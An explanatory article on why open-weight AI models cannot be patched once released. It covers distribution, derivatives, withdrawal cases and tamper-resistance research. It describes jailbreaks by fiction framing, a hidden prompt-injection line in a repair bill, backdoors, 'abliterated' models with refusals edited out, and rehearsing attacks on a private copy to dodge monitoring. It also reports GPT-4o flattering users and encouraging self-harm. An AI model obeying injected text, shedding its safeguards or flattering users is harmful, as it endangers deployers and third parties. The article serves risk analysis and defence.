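# Why vulnerabilities in released open-weight AI models cannot be patched

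## What is an open-weight model, and what would it mean to patch one?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to an input. Once a developer (here, the organisation that trained and released the model) puts the weights online, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. In ordinary computing, a patch is a change that removes a flaw from the product itself. Browser makers release patches every few weeks, and a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can update it in a similar way. It is less clear what a patch would be for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

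An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that add the training data and code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Such releases are rare. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires an account of the training data, and *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked supplied one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot reproduce a model from scratch without the data and code. They can alter the weights they received, but they cannot retrain the model without the data or code that caused a fault.

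### What a release contains

Developers usually publish open-weight models on a model hub, a site for sharing and downloading models. The largest is Hugging Face. A model's page is in effect a folder of files, and the weights take up nearly all the space. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) estimates that loading it requires at least eleven high-end graphics processors, at roughly $25,000 each. Other models are far smaller. The paper also mentions an 8-billion-weight relative of DeepSeek-R1 that runs on a personal computer.

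The remaining files are small, but the model is of little use without them:

- The tokenizer cuts text into short pieces and gives each piece a number, because the model computes only with numbers.
- The chat template is a short script that arranges instructions, user messages and earlier replies into one long text, with the separators that the model met in training.
- The configuration records the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers, along with default settings for generating text.
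- The licence sets out what users may do.

Editing the chat template can change how a model behaves without changing its weights, so these files can contain flaws too. The licence has no technical effect. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it, and conclude that such terms are often hard to enforce.

### Downloaded and hosted copies

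With a hosted model, the user sends text to a company's servers, through a chat page or a programming interface (an API), and gets a reply. The weights stay on the servers, whereas a user who downloads a model has a copy of its weights.

One model can exist in both forms. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published that day, said the company had promised to release the full weights by 4 November. The weights came out on 4 November, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For those twelve days, the public could use the model only through a service that Moonshot could change or switch off. After the release, Moonshot still controlled its own copy of the model but could not control copies held by others.

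Developers have commercial reasons to give up that control. Demand for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 exceeded the company's computing capacity within three days of its launch in July, and Krywko (2026) observed in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights could spread the model well beyond the company's own machines. Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. They use a product run by a deployer, an organisation or person that has put the weights into a service. A deployer may own its hardware, rent it, or pay another firm to host the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights, deployer or not, is a weight holder.

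Solaiman and colleagues write that a benefit of local hosting is that users can keep the same version of a model without depending on anyone outside. A hospital that has spent months validating a model would want this. They also list a risk, that outsiders can barely monitor the local copy, if at all. Both arise because the developer does not run the copy. This also makes the model hard to repair, and Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

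### Models made from other models

A derivative is a model that someone has made from another model. There are four common ways to make one.

- **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on new data, for instance to teach it a specialist subject or a house style. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training.
- **Quantization** stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory. Some loss of quality may follow.
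- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them.
- **Distillation** trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The new model has weights of its own.

These steps tend to follow one another. Suppose a developer publishes a model called Alder, with 30 billion weights at 16 bits each, as a 60-gigabyte download. An insurance company fine-tunes Alder on its old correspondence, gets a model that drafts decent claims letters, and uploads it as Alder-Claims. A hobbyist who likes how Alder-Claims writes quantizes it from 16 bits per weight to 4 and uploads it under a new name. Her file is about 15 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. Almost none of the numbers in it match those in the developer's file. The developer took no part in either step and may not know about either, and whether the hobbyist's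 page mentions Alder is largely up to her.

Modified copies of real models appear within days. *Models*, Hugging Face's live catalogue, listed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 as trending in late October 2026, eleven days after DeepSeek had last updated it. The same page already listed a quantized version from an unrelated group, one build labelled "uncensored" and another labelled "abliterated", which means that someone had edited the weights to suppress refusals. Hugging Face counted about 1.38 million downloads of the quantized version and 117,000 of DeepSeek's original, so an attempt to reach the model's users through DeepSeek's page would have missed most of them.

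### How many models there are, and how capable

That catalogue held 3,192,960 models in late October. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced the chipmaker's agreement to buy the hub, reported more than 18 million users. Many of the hub's models are derivatives. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 more arriving each day. By the autumn edition, that total had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026).

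The headline number overstates how many models matter in practice. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"*, an article on the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 that draws on the summer report, gave a total of 2.96 million public model repositories, of which 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. About 44,000 repositories, or 1.5% of the total, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights drew 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion drew 1%. Most downloaded copies are therefore of small models, which are much less capable than the best ones.

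However, the most capable open-weight models are close behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Raschka measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of capability tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

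Other measures give similar figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and 凤凰网 reported two to five months from the autumn Hugging Face survey. The lag has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A composite score also hides weak spots. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With those reservations, a permanent flaw in a leading open-weight model is a flaw in a system about as capable as the best commercial product of three or four months earlier.

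### Three kinds of flaw

Here, a flaw is any behaviour or property of a model that breaks its safety, security or privacy policy. A flaw that an attacker can exploit is a vulnerability. Three kinds recur in the research on released models, and Alder can serve as the example for each.

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose Alder refuses to write malicious software but complies when the user presents the request as a scene from a novel. The user is the attacker in this case. The developer would patch the flaw by training Alder further, until it refused the disguised request too but still helped actual novelists.

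A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. Alder might normally write sound program code but insert a security hole whenever a prompt contains one particular string of characters. In this case, the victim is the person typing the prompt. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the testers don't know the string.

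*Extractable training data* results from memorization, which happens when a model's weights store training text in a way that lets the model reproduce it verbatim or nearly so. For example, someone gives Alder the opening words of an old email, and Alder continues with the rest, including the sender's telephone number. The sender may never have heard of Alder. Anyone who copies the weights also copies the telephone number, in a form that a text search of the file would not find.

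### What a patch does

Patching ordinary software takes three steps: the maker writes a fix, delivers it as an update, and users install it. A computer is safe only once the update is installed. Until then, a published fix can increase the risk, because it shows anyone who reads it where the vulnerability is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a recent example from Firefox. The browser's source code is public, so fixes can appear there before the update reaches users. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI described how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, each requiring a single click from the victim.

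Coordinated disclosure exists to manage this interval. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can act on it, and publishes the details only after an agreed period, often around 90 days, during which the maker prepares and ships the update. The usual justification for keeping the public unaware of a danger for those weeks is that a fix will be available when they end.

For a hosted model, the three steps are nearly one. The developer can retrain the model and replace the weights on its servers. If that takes too long, it can change the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, or put a filter in front of the model that blocks a known jailbreak. Everyone's next message goes to the altered system, and users install nothing and may not notice. A filter is a mitigation, which means it reduces harm while the flaw remains in the weights, but the distinction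 matters little on a hosted service because every request has to pass through the filter. None of these changes guarantees a good repair. Retraining, for example, may stop one phrasing of a jailbreak and miss the next, but the developer can try again the following day on every copy that its users can reach.

To patch Alder in the full sense, by contrast, its developer would have to produce weights without the flaw, get them to everyone who holds the old ones, and have all of those people switch. The insurance company would then need to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights, and the hobbyist would need to repeat the quantization. The developer can produce the new weights and publish them as Alder 1.1, but it has no way to do the rest.

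## Why can the developer not repair copies that are already out?

Even the first step of a patch, writing the fix, is hard for any AI company, including those that keep their weights private.

### Writing the fix

A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can usually identify the lines that cause it. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that most security patches change only a few lines of code. With Alder, nobody knows which part makes it write malicious software for a supposed novelist. The program running Alder does arithmetic on billions of weights to produce each word of a reply, and it uses the same weights for replies about cookery and contract law. Zingg and colleagues describe this as the lack of a clear link between a model's weights and its behaviour.

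The developer therefore has to collect examples of the disguised request, pair each with a refusal, and train Alder on the pairs. For each pair, the training software calculates which way every weight should move to make the refusal more likely, and moves it slightly. After thousands of these steps, Alder refuses the examples, but its replies to other prompts have also changed because they depend on the same weights. Alder may now refuse to help a crime writer with a plausible burglary scene, or it may refuse the disguised request when it is presented as a scene from a novel but still comply when it is presented as a scene from a stage play. The developer can look for such effects, but it can only test a sample of prompts.

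Zingg and colleagues report that neither fine-tuning nor unlearning (training meant to make a model lose a behaviour or knowledge) reliably removes a vulnerability, and that the vulnerability sometimes just becomes better hidden. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Zingg and colleagues conclude that only retraining from scratch is certain to remove a vulnerability, and that developers are unlikely to pay for it each time one is discovered.

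Even retraining may not fix jailbreaks. It removes a fault if the developer knows the cause and leaves it out. Training again with the same recipe would probably produce a model with much the same weakness, and Zingg and colleagues say that a model can produce unsafe text even when its data and training process are safe. They limit their judgement to current methods, so someone may yet find a cheap and reliable repair, but it would still have to reach the copies already released.

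A company that hosts its model can sometimes restore an older version instead of repairing the current one. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version without having to locate the fault in the weights. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI had no way to reverse that release.

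### Getting the fix to the people who hold copies

If the retraining works, the developer can publish Alder 1.1. Updates to ordinary software reach users through an app store, a package manager or an automatic updater, but Zingg and colleagues find no established equivalent for models. A downloaded model can run without an internet connection, so its users may never learn that an update exists.

Model hubs keep versions of the models they host. On Hugging Face, each model's page is a repository that stores every change as a revision with its own identifier. The *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page, where the company Runway ML published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, listed 21 revisions at one point and 23 in a later copy. A program that asks for a model by name normally gets the newest revision, so if a developer uploads repaired weights to the same page, software that downloads the model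 afresh will receive them.

Many users fall outside that group. Someone who loads the file from their own disk has no further contact with the hub. Careful deployers often pin the version, which means they write the identifier of one revision into their settings so that their software always loads exactly those files. The developer's repair then doesn't reach them until someone edits the settings. Pinning is still good practice, because it guarantees that the model in use is the one the deployer tested and protects against an intruder who takes over the page and swaps in poisoned weights.

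People also often convert models to other formats so that they run in different programs. One uploader converted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a software library called Lucid, using a copy from someone else's page. According to the converted model's page on Hugging Face, the uploader checked that its results matched the source numerically. A conversion that accurate also preserves any flaw in the weights. Hugging Face does not track downloads of the converted model, according to the same page, so there is no public count of how many people would need a replacement.

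Whoever made a conversion has to redo it, or someone else has to do it for them. The repairs also have to happen in order, so Alder's hobbyist can do nothing until the insurance company has finished. If 40% of people at each link do their part, a repair gets through two links 16% of the time. Zingg and colleagues add that an update may not work on a model that its user has altered, or may break the system built around the model. Add-on patches, which willing deployers can install alongside a model, would avoid some of this work.

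A developer cannot build an update channel into a model's weights, because they are numbers that some other program reads. Weights cannot display a warning or refuse to start until the user installs a patch, as ordinary programs can. The program that reads them could check a list of withdrawn versions before loading anything, and this might help people who wanted to stay up to date but had not heard about the withdrawal. Anyone else could delete the check or use a different program.

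### Getting people to install it

A deployer that hears about Alder 1.1 may still decline it. A hospital would have to repeat its months of validation. A company that has tuned its prompts to Alder's behavior may find that the new version formats its answers differently or refuses some ordinary requests. The deployer would have to deal with these problems immediately, but how much it benefits from the update depends on the flaw.

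Most software vulnerabilities endanger the organisation running the software, which can protect itself by installing the patch. Zingg and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are different because they can endanger people who never touched the model, for example when someone uses a jailbroken model to learn how to make a biological weapon. The attacker has no reason to install a patch that would make the model less useful to him, and updates by honest users do not stop him.

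That last point holds for an attacker who has his own copy, but it is too strong for one who relies on other people's services. If the insurance company offers Alder-Claims through a public chat page, a visitor can try the novel trick there, and a repaired model would stop him. Updating deployers' copies therefore helps somewhat, and a simple formula shows roughly how much.

Let *f* be the share of cases in which the fix works, *r* the share of deployers that the fix reaches, and *a* the share of those that install it. The exposure left, as a fraction of what it was before the fix, is

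exposure left = 1 − *f* × *r* × *a*

Suppose the fix stops 90% of attempts where it is installed, reaches half of deployers, and is installed by 40% of those it reaches. It then stops 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of all attempts, leaving 82% of the original exposure. These figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows how much each step limits the fix.

| Situation | *f* | *r* | *a* | Exposure left |
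|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 82% |
| The fix works every time | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% |
| The fix reaches every deployer | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 64% |
| Every deployer it reaches installs it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 55% |
| Hosted model, updated on the developer's servers | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Copy held by an attacker | 0.9 | any | 0 | 100% |

Perfecting the fix gains two percentage points, because most deployers never run it. The hosted model does far better with the same imperfect fix.

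The formula weights all deployers equally and assumes that the fix works equally well for each. Deployers vary widely in size, so it makes more sense to count their shares of use than the number of organisations. If one firm handles half of all conversations with Alder, persuading that firm matters more than reaching hundreds of small ones.

The formula needs a separate term for attackers with their own copies. If they make a share *h* of all attempts, the total remaining exposure is 1 − (1 − *h*) × *f* × *r* × *a*. If *h* is one half and the other values are the same as in the starting case, 91% of the exposure remains. With the same *h*, half would remain even if every deployer installed a perfect fix.

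### Taking a model down

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model once its weights are available for public download. They consider removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated people can still get the model if anyone has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere. They add that the developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

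Four withdrawals can be used to check these claims. The earliest involved the original LLaMA, a large language model that Meta had never meant to publish openly. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to researchers who applied for them. In early March someone posted the weights as a torrent, which lets users share files directly between their computers. Meta asked websites to take down copies and links, but the torrent had no central server to shut down, and the weights continued to circulate.

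Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024, deleting the language model WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours of its release by researchers at Microsoft Research Asia. In a post quoted by Android Authority, the team apologised for accidentally missing a required step, toxicity testing. The deletion made little difference because several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it again to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

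WizardLM-2 also remained available commercially. The hosting company OctoAI had added it to its service almost as soon as it came out. After the withdrawal, OctoAI was still inviting customers to try the model under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone who searched for the original name could have missed it. Microsoft had not reported a particular flaw in the model, so the case is little evidence about harm, but it does show that a release can become permanent within a few hours.

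Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for much longer. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. A dataset's owners can delete images, but that does not change a model that has already trained on them. David Thiel, the Stanford researcher behind the report, therefore told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could also stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download.

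Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024, about eight months later. The company called this a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But an article in the AI Incident Database says the removal seemed to be a response to questions its writers had been asking about the model.

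The removal broke programs that fetched the model from Runway's address. One Hugging Face user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, advised others to use a different copy in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*. Several were available on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, on a page unconnected with Runway, describes its files as a mirror of the retired model and supplies the few lines of code needed to run it. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* links to a file with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and a match means that the two files are, for practical purposes, identical. The archive also links to a version converted to 16-bit precision. Its stated purpose is to preserve an old model for legitimate uses such as testing.

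Google's withdrawal of Gemma, its family of open-weight models, was narrower from the start. In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Her letter to Google became public on 31 October, and within hours the company announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended. Developers could still use the model through Google's API, according to VentureBeat.

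In a second letter, dated 19 November, Blackburn (2025) wrote that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, and that removing Gemma from AI Studio did nothing to stop them. She added that Gemini, Google's flagship hosted model, did not invent the accusation when given the same question, and took this as proof that Google could have prevented it. The comparison suggests that Google could have released a better model, but Google still has no way to change Gemma on other people's machines. Blackburn also demanded that the company shut its models down until it can control them. Google could do this for Gemini, but not for the copies of Gemma that others already hold.

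Google's hosted version of Gemma 3 seems to have gone offline later. In *Gemma 3 API not working*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that requests to Gemma 3 had begun to fail while the newer Gemma 4 still worked. Some wanted the old model back. Anyone who had downloaded Gemma 3 could keep using it.

All four cases support what Bengio and colleagues write about determined users. They may also be right that removal deters casual users, but these cases cannot settle that because nobody counted the people who found a dead link and gave up.

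### What the developer can still correct

An open-weight release also contains files that people wrote and can read, and it depends on software that other people maintain. Flaws in these parts can be fixed in the usual ways.

- **Loading code.** Some models come with scripts that run on the user's computer when the model loads. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found malicious scripts of this kind on Hugging Face. Reviewers can read such a script, and its owner can correct or delete it.
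- **Serving software.** The program that runs the model and answers requests is ordinary software. Its makers can patch it and ship the update through the usual channels.
- **File formats.** Some older formats for storing weights can also carry instructions that the computer executes on opening the file. The safetensors format stores the numbers without executable code.
- **Chat templates and tokenizer settings.** A misplaced separator or a wrong rule for cutting up text can make a sound model answer badly. The correction is often a line or two.

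Contributors made several repairs of this sort to the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 page. They added a safetensors version of the model, updated the settings of the scheduler (which controls the steps that turn noise into a picture), and fixed a problem with loading the 16-bit files. None of these changes altered what the model had learned from LAION-5B. The safer file format protects the computer that opens the file, but the model still produces the same images.

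A developer can add a standing instruction to Alder's chat template that tells the model to refuse requests for malicious software, even in fiction. This may reduce the number of successful jailbreaks, but it does not remove the vulnerability, and anyone who has the weights can delete the instruction.

Corrected files also have to reach people, and that can take more effort than the correction itself. Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, is a well-known case. Many people ran it with llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The program has its own file format, which stores the tokenizer settings in the same file as the weights. At first llama.cpp split text by a rule that did not match Llama 3's, so it divided long numbers, for example, in the wrong places. The program's maintainers corrected this within weeks.

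Files converted before the correction did not record which rule to use. For these files, the updated program used a default that was wrong for Llama 3 and warned users to regenerate the file. Uploaders had to repeat their conversions, and their users had to download several gigabytes to get a change of a few characters. The new files fixed the problem completely because the error was never in Llama 3's weights.

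## Which vulnerabilities still matter once anyone can hold the weights?

Once a model's weights are public, some of its flaws lose most of their importance, because the people who would exploit them have easier ways to get what they want. Other flaws become more dangerous, and one threat disappears. Which of these applies depends on who attacks, who is harmed, and who controls the copy under attack.

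### Attacker, victim and control

Besides jailbreaks, backdoors and extractable training data, the comparison needs four other threats.

*Prompt injection* occurs when a model treats text from an attacker as instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, though the two overlap. A jailbreaker usually types prompts to get forbidden output, while the person behind a prompt injection may never use the model and may control only a web page, email or document that the model later reads. If the insurance company lets Alder-Claims read repair bills, for example, a fraudster could add a line to his bill, in white letters on a white background, telling the model to recommend full payment.

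An *adversarial input* contains small alterations that make a model misread it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the example of an image model that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign after changes too slight for people to see. *Code execution from model files* covers malicious loading scripts and unsafe file formats. In *model theft*, an outsider copies private weights or reconstructs a model's behaviour by querying it many times.

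| Threat | Who attacks | Who suffers | Who controls the copy | Effect of public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, own copy | A weight holder | Third parties, such as victims of malware | The attacker | A new jailbreak adds little |
| Jailbreak, someone else's product | A user of the product | The deployer and third parties | The deployer | The attacker can prepare on a public copy |
| Prompt injection | Someone who writes what the model will read | The user or deployer | The user or deployer | The attacker can prepare on a public copy |
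| Adversarial input | Someone who supplies an altered image or text | Whoever relies on the answer | Usually the deployer | The attacker can calculate the alteration from the weights |
| Backdoor | Whoever planted it | Whoever relies on the model | The victim, or the victim's supplier | The backdoor spreads with every copy |
| Extractable training data | Anyone who can query the model | People whose text is in the training data | Often the attacker | Nobody can limit or monitor the queries |
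| Code execution from model files | Whoever wrote the malicious file | Whoever loads it | The victim | More people load files from strangers |
| Model theft | An outsider | The developer | The developer | Nothing is left to steal |

Theft of the weights stops being a threat once a model is released, because anyone can download them. It is still a threat to weights that remain private. Moonshot had to guard Kimi K3.1 Pro until it released the weights, and the insurance company would have to guard Alder-Claims if it had kept that model private.

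Backdoors and leaks harm people who never chose the risk. The programmer whose copy of Alder inserts a security hole would install a repair if one existed and she heard about it, though further training may not remove a backdoor. The person whose telephone number is in Alder's weights is worse off because she has no copy to repair. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it easier for any one participant to insert a backdoor and harder to establish who was responsible.

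In a post, NVIDIA argues against listing most model flaws in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and places nearly all of these flaws outside the weights. According to NVIDIA, a model that is jailbroken or recites its training data is doing what it was trained to do, and the fault lies with an application that failed to screen queries or restrict access. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for deliberately planted backdoors, because the poisoned weights are a specific object that people can identify and track.

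This division of responsibility is reasonable for a hosted product but works less well for a downloaded one. Someone who extracts a telephone number from his own copy of Alder does not have to go through an application, and he can switch off any filter the developer shipped with the model. Casper and colleagues call switching off the filter trivial for anyone with access to the model.

### When the attacker can change the model

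Someone who wants malicious software and has Alder on his laptop could present his request as a scene from a novel. He could also alter the model so that it no longer refuses, or download a copy that somebody else has altered. Because he already has these options, he would gain almost nothing if a researcher published a second trick involving a stage play.

When OpenAI released its own open-weight models, it acknowledged in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past their refusals. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, describes a cybercrime forum where one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool that removes the safeguards.

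The novel trick is more useful against the insurance company's public chat page. A visitor there cannot alter the model, so he needs an input that works on the unmodified version. Because Alder-Claims can also be downloaded, he can try thousands of phrasings on his own copy and enter only the successful one on the chat page. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists rate limits and abuse monitoring among the defences against an attacker who can only send prompts, but neither can detect attempts made on a private copy.

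The same is true of the fraudster with the repair bill. Rehearsal matters even more to him because he may get only one chance to submit the bill. Rehearsal has limits in both cases, because the company may have added a filter that the attacker cannot inspect. It may also run a private fine-tune, and then his success depends on how well attacks carry over from the public model.

### How well refusals survive tampering

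The claim that a weight holder doesn't need jailbreaks holds only if altering a model is easy and leaves it useful. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

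The team subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, to represent a company that damages a model's safeguards by accident. Six altered the weights to make the model comply with harmful requests. The last interfered with the model's internal calculations while it ran, without changing the weights.

To measure safety, the researchers gave each altered model harmful requests and scored its answers with StrongREJECT, a test that gives a refusal 0 and a specific, convincing harmful answer close to 1. To measure capability, they used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For each combination of model and form of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among the settings that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value.

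The limit on lost capability matters because a damaged model can look more dangerous than it is. It may agree to any request but be too impaired to help much. When the researchers dropped the limit and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one form of tampering cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit in place, every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one form of tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The six malicious alterations averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, so an attacker would not have needed to choose carefully among them. Interfering with the calculations had a milder effect on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so a deployer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to.

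More safety training by the original developer did not reliably help. Among the Qwen3 models, the versions that the developer had trained further generally held up slightly better than the raw versions. Among the Llama models, the pattern was reversed, apparently because the trained versions gave better answers once they stopped refusing.

The defended models did little better than the others. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case score of 0.88, and a version with a defence called CRL scored 0.87. CRL gave some protection against accidental damage, lowering the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Another defence, TAR, cut the worst-case score by 0.12, but it weakened the model more than most deployers would accept. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from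 answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, which gave them 21 more defended versions to attack. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model's abilities intact. Two of them reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to less than 10%, and the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70.

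These results are much worse than the developers of such defences had led people to expect. According to Casper and colleagues, cited in the TamperBench paper, papers that propose defences often report that the defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside testers have found that the best survive several hundred. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* had already warned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

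The main experiments cover only models far smaller than the leading open-weight systems. A shorter trial on two larger models found no sign that size helps (Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93). The main experiments were also limited to models that have harmful knowledge and were trained to refuse harmful requests. They did not test models that never acquired that knowledge, which might be harder to misuse. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, but these companies can inspect the training data and withdraw the service.

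### Models that others have already altered

Many weight holders can download an altered model instead of altering one themselves. In May 2026 NPR reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that altering a model this way used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it.

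Other counts use different definitions, so they do not form a single trend. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 models in July, but that figure also includes those tagged "uncensored" and "heretic". *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) had found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, using a much longer list of search terms that included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models whose makers had little interest in removing safeguards. Even that larger total was about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face at the time.

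The label is usually accurate, but it overstates how readily the models comply. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on a set of unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. The study's author chose the models largely because they were big and recent, so the averages may not hold for all 8,608. Size made no clear difference among those tested. A modified model with 14 billion weights complied more often than several much larger ones.

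A commercial market is also beginning to form. At the end of August 2026, a startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 without its built-in refusals, about a month after the Chinese company Z.ai published the original, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The startup presents it as a tool for security testing and says the model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

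The harm these models do is much harder to measure than their number, because they run on private machines. NPR's evidence of misuse is anecdotal and includes a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an uncensored model to research explosives. Security researchers and police can also use a model that doesn't refuse, for example to simulate an attack and prepare for it.

### Are jailbreak reports on open models pointless?

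All this supports an objection to research that finds and publishes jailbreaks for open-weight models. A report of a flaw is useful if someone can act on it. The developer cannot repair the copies already released, and a malicious weight holder has a model with its safeguards removed and does not need the jailbreak. On this view, a researcher who announces a new jailbreak for Alder has reported something that neither of them can use.

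The researcher Javier Rando made a related complaint about jailbreak papers, on open and closed models alike, in an April 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a machine-learning conference. He argued that everyone already knows role-play can defeat a model's refusals, so another fictional scenario teaches nothing new, and neither does a small variation that gets past the latest patch. He made exceptions for attacks that break a defence its makers had called robust, reveal a new type of threat, or work on systems in public use. Some of his colleagues disagreed, telling him that even incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough.

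His exception for systems in public use covers many open-weight models. The visitor to the insurance company's chat page has to use a jailbreak, so the company needs to know which ones work. OpenAI tells businesses in its model card that they may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. They can't choose those safeguards sensibly without knowing which attacks work against the model.

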